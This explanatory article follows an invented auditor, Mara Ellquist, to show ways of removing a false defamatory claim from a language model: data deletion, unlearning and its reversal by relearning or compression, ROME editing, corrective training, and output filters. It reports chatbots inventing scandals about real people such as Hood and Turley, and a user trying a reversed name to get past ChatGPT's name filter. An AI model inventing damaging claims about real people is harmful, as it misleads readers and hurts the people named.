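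Deleting whole documents can also remove true statements. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) kept the documents but excluded certain words from the loss, so the model read these words without learning to write them. The excluded words were those whose probability had risen most in an earlier, harmful round of training on medical advice. Excluding them cut the rate of emergent misalignment by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while excluding the same number of random words had no effect. In Llama, the words that mattered tended to express unwarranted certainty and were less often medical terms. A developer could similarly keep a page about Ellquist's career but exclude the words "known for unreliable audits" from the loss.

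### Three deletions for Ellquist

The table extends the invented retraining example, in which the model makes the claim 6% of the time, to three possible deletions.

| Documents deleted | Rate of the claim | True statements about her |
|---|---|---|
| The blog post | 5.5% | Almost unchanged |
| The post, the reworded copy and the model-written summary | About 1% | Mostly unchanged |
| Every document that names her | About the rate for any auditor | Mostly lost |

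Deleting the post alone does little because the copy remains. Deleting all three critical documents works much better and leaves the biography, the favourable profile and her own report. The model would lose a true fact only if none of the remaining documents contained it, for example if only the blogger mentioned which department she had audited.

Deleting every mention of Ellquist would probably also leave the model unable to identify her as an auditor, as the Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues suggests. The model might then decline to answer questions about her, or it might produce a worse false claim, as ChatGPT did about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

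Choosing which documents to delete by influence score would instead remove Ellquist's own report first, because it is the largest single contributor. Deleting it would erase evidence of her good work, and the model might also get worse at similar facts about other people, as in the FTRACE-TREX tests.

The second deletion is the best of the three, and someone can find its documents just by searching for her name and reading six pages.

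### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to give the same result as deleting material from the training data, without retraining the model from scratch. The developer trains the finished model a little further on a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and often on a retain set of material to keep. A forget set about one person may contain only a few hundred questions and answers, so this takes far less computation than pretraining. Most of the delay comes from testing and releasing the changed model.

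The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step and raises the loss on the forget set. Nothing stops the loss from rising indefinitely, and this can ruin the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less hard as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its original one, the strength of the push is:

push = 2 × r^β / (1 + r^β)

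The push starts at 1, as in gradient ascent. With β set to 0.1, it falls to 0.4 by the time the answer is a million times less likely than at the start.

TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, tests unlearning on 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. A model learns about all of them and then unlearns some. It passes if a statistical test cannot distinguish it (p > 0.1) from a model never trained on the unlearned authors.

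Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, compared seven unlearning methods on Llama 3, which had a general ability score of 0.62 beforehand. Gradient ascent lowered the score to zero and still failed the test. NPO lowered it to 0.23 and failed with a p-value of 0.03. Only UNLEARN, their own method, passed, with a score of 0.60.

RWKU, another 2024 benchmark, uses 200 real famous people and gives the unlearning method only the name of the person to forget. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses RWKU to test a method that makes forbidden words about a person, such as Stephen King, less likely through rewards. The method needed about 1/22 as much text per person as NPO and was about as effective at forgetting, although NPO better preserved the model's general ability. According to the paper, a comprehensive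 forget set is hard to obtain in practice. The developer can use such a method without tracing the claim, but a trace could provide better text to forget.

### Does the forgotten claim come back?

A model can pass one test and still produce the claim when asked in a different way. Lizzo and Heck made a model unlearn TOFU facts in English, then repeated the test in other languages. The model passed in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. This matters to anyone who is discussed in more than one language.

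In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) tried to make two models forget Elon Musk, using 300 questions and answers about him. They then asked multiple-choice questions that described him without naming him, using only questions the models had answered correctly before unlearning. Qwen3-8B still got 58 to 69% right, depending on the unlearning method, and wrote his name in its reasoning about nine times out of ten. Llama 3 8B got only 35 to 40% right, but its accuracy on questions about similar people also fell, from 100% to between 37 and 52%.

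Maharjan and Liu conclude that unlearning mostly hides what the model knows. But two of the three methods hid little in Qwen, whose answers to direct questions hardly changed either. Their word overlap with the correct answers fell only from 0.31 to 0.27 or 0.28. For little-known people, the models never wrote the name in their reasoning but still answered 60 to 90% of the indirect questions correctly.

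This is a serious failure if the goal is to keep a secret. Ellquist's complaint is different, because most of the harm comes from the model's answers to people who type her name. A method that reliably kept the claim out of those answers would help her, even if a riddle about an auditor could still elicit it.

A bigger problem for her is that the claim may return after later changes to the model. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors and then trained it on harmless text. Training on other facts about the forgotten authors brought back few of their names, but training on questions about different authors with the same sentence structure brought back many more. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the other facts restored no names, while a few training steps on the similarly structured questions restored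 them. If the same happens with judgements, training on "Jonas Reed is known for careful audits" could revive the claim about Ellquist. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names much less likely to return.

Compression can undo unlearning too. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. Four-bit storage allows only 16 values within each group of parameters. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9% of parameters rounded to the same value before and after standard unlearning, and that compression brought back over 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings.

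Newer methods seem to reduce this problem. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) updates only the layers most important for forgetting and reports that much more of the forgetting survives compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested another method on news articles and books. After four-bit compression, the score for remembered facts rose by 9 points to 29 for the news, but fell by 5 points to 25 for the books.

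Unlearning the accusation may also remove true statements about Ellquist. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that models unlearned facts more easily if they had learned them from several paraphrases, but that it was hard to remove one fact on its own when it had appeared in the same passage as others. The reworded copy might therefore make the accusation easier to unlearn, but a blog post that mixed the accusation with accurate details of her career would make it harder to remove only the accusation.

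### Editing the stored fact

Editing replaces one answer with another by changing a small part of the model. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats one layer as a lookup table in which a list of numbers representing the name, the key k, retrieves another list representing what the model associates with it. If W is the layer's matrix of parameters and v is the desired result, the edited matrix is:

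new W = W + (v − W k) (C⁻¹ k)ᵀ / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C describes the keys that the layer usually receives, and it limits how much the edit affects them. In the simplest case, where C has no effect, another key of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to Ellquist's gets 90% of the change. An edit could therefore also change what the model says about someone with a similar name.

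The calculation takes minutes for a small model and doesn't require the training data, but related statements often fail to change. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this with about 5,000 edits. If an edit makes someone Johnny Depp's son, for instance, the model should also treat him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods often missed such consequences, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. The models in that test are now several years old, but the difficulty is basic. Models trained on a fact in one direction often can't state it in reverse. Similarly, an edit to what follows Ellquist's name may not change the answer to "Which city auditor does unreliable work?"

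Editing also requires a correct replacement for the claim. A wrong date of birth can be replaced with the right one, but to replace "unreliable", the developer would have to choose between another opinion, such as "careful", and a neutral statement that she is a city auditor. The neutral statement is easier to defend.

### Adding corrective text

A developer can also leave the critical documents in place and train the model on better answers. It might write a few hundred varied questions about Ellquist with accurate answers and include them in the next round of post-training. This takes little work and doesn't require a trace.

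A trace may still show where corrections will have the most effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to choose 2.5% of the post-training examples for four models with about one to seven billion parameters. They wanted to change how often the models declined to answer questions with no known answer. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting only their answers shifted the models strongly in the intended direction, more than rewriting the answers in random examples did.

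This suggests that influence scores can be more useful for choosing what to rewrite than what to delete. The result concerns a general behavior, but a relevant one, because a model that declines to describe people it has little information about would make fewer false claims about them. Nobody has shown that the same approach changes how a model evaluates one particular person.

A corrected opinion may also be less stable than the one it replaces. In survey experiments by Liu and colleagues, DPO on balanced data left slanted models almost unchanged, and removing a strong slant with DPO required a clear majority of opposing examples. Some training sequences that included GRPO never restored balance with any mixture of examples the researchers tried. Models whose first slant had been reversed by later training were also easier to shift again, for example with instructions in the prompt.

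### Correcting the published page

The blogger could correct the post or take it down. Search-based answers can change within days, as Kevin Roose found when he added hidden text to his website. A claim stored in the model itself can change only with the next model, and only if the developer collects the page again instead of reusing an old copy. Changing the post might still be worthwhile, since Brazilek and colleagues found some evidence that even 125 Wikipedia edits can affect what models learn about the subjects of those edits.

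Ellquist needs to know where the accusation appears, but not whether the model learned it there. She can ask the blogger to remove it without waiting for a developer to admit using the post. The reworded copy would stay online unless she found it and had it removed too, and neither removal would change the summary in the developer's data.

Removing the accusation is probably better than adding a note that denies it. A denial such as "We no longer believe that Mara Ellquist is known for unreliable audits" repeats the damaging words next to her name.

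### Blocking the output

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message instead of writing the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names that caused the same error, including those of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter stopped the model's output before it reached the user. TechSpot reported that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, much as it had invented a criminal record for Hood.

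Willison (2024) noted that the filter affected only the consumer apps. Businesses that used OpenAI's models directly could still get answers containing the names, so the filter had not corrected whatever the models had learned.

The filter also affected everyone who shared a name with one of these people. 404 Media reported that it was unclear which David Mayer had caused the problem, and that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards didn't get around the filter. OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer in less than a day, according to ZME Science, which also noted that Brian Hood is a very common name. The filter reacted to the names in any context, so it also blocked the true and favourable story that Hood had exposed wrongdoing, and a teacher could not have used ChatGPT to write a school report for a pupil with the same name.

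Ellquist's name is unusual, so blocking it would affect few other people, but users could no longer learn anything about her from the chatbot. A more precise filter could use a second model to check answers that mention her and remove only attacks on her audits. It would have to catch rewordings such as "her reviews cannot be trusted", and checking each answer would take some extra computation.

### Is a trace necessary?

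One view is that a developer does not need a trace, because it can block or unlearn a claim without knowing its source. This is clearly right for a claim like the one about Holmen, where there may be no document that contains the accusation and could be deleted. It is also right in an emergency, since a filter can work within hours.

The opposing view is that the claim will return with the next model trained on the same text. This is a strong argument against relying on unlearning or editing, because both change only one model and the developer would have to repeat them for its successor. It is a weaker argument against blocking, because a filter sits outside the model. Benj Edwards, who investigated the blocked names for Ars Technica, dated the filter to April 2023 in a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. The filter was still blocking Hood's name in December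 2024, after OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's main model. But a filter protects people only in the products that use it, and other companies may train on the same blog post.

Deleting a traced document doesn't guarantee a lasting correction either. The developer's next crawl could collect a new copy from another website, or a rewriting model could produce another summary. To keep the accusation out, the developer would have to check each new corpus for her name and read the documents that mention it.

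Ellquist therefore needs a fairly simple trace. A name search would find the documents to leave out of the next model's training data, and the developer could block the specific accusation in the meantime. Influence scores would be worth computing if a model trained without any of the critical documents that named her still made the claim. Even then, the scores might point to thousands of ordinary articles about auditors, and writing corrective examples would make more sense than deleting all those articles. The developer should also ask each new model what Ellquist is known for, several times and in different words, before releasing it.
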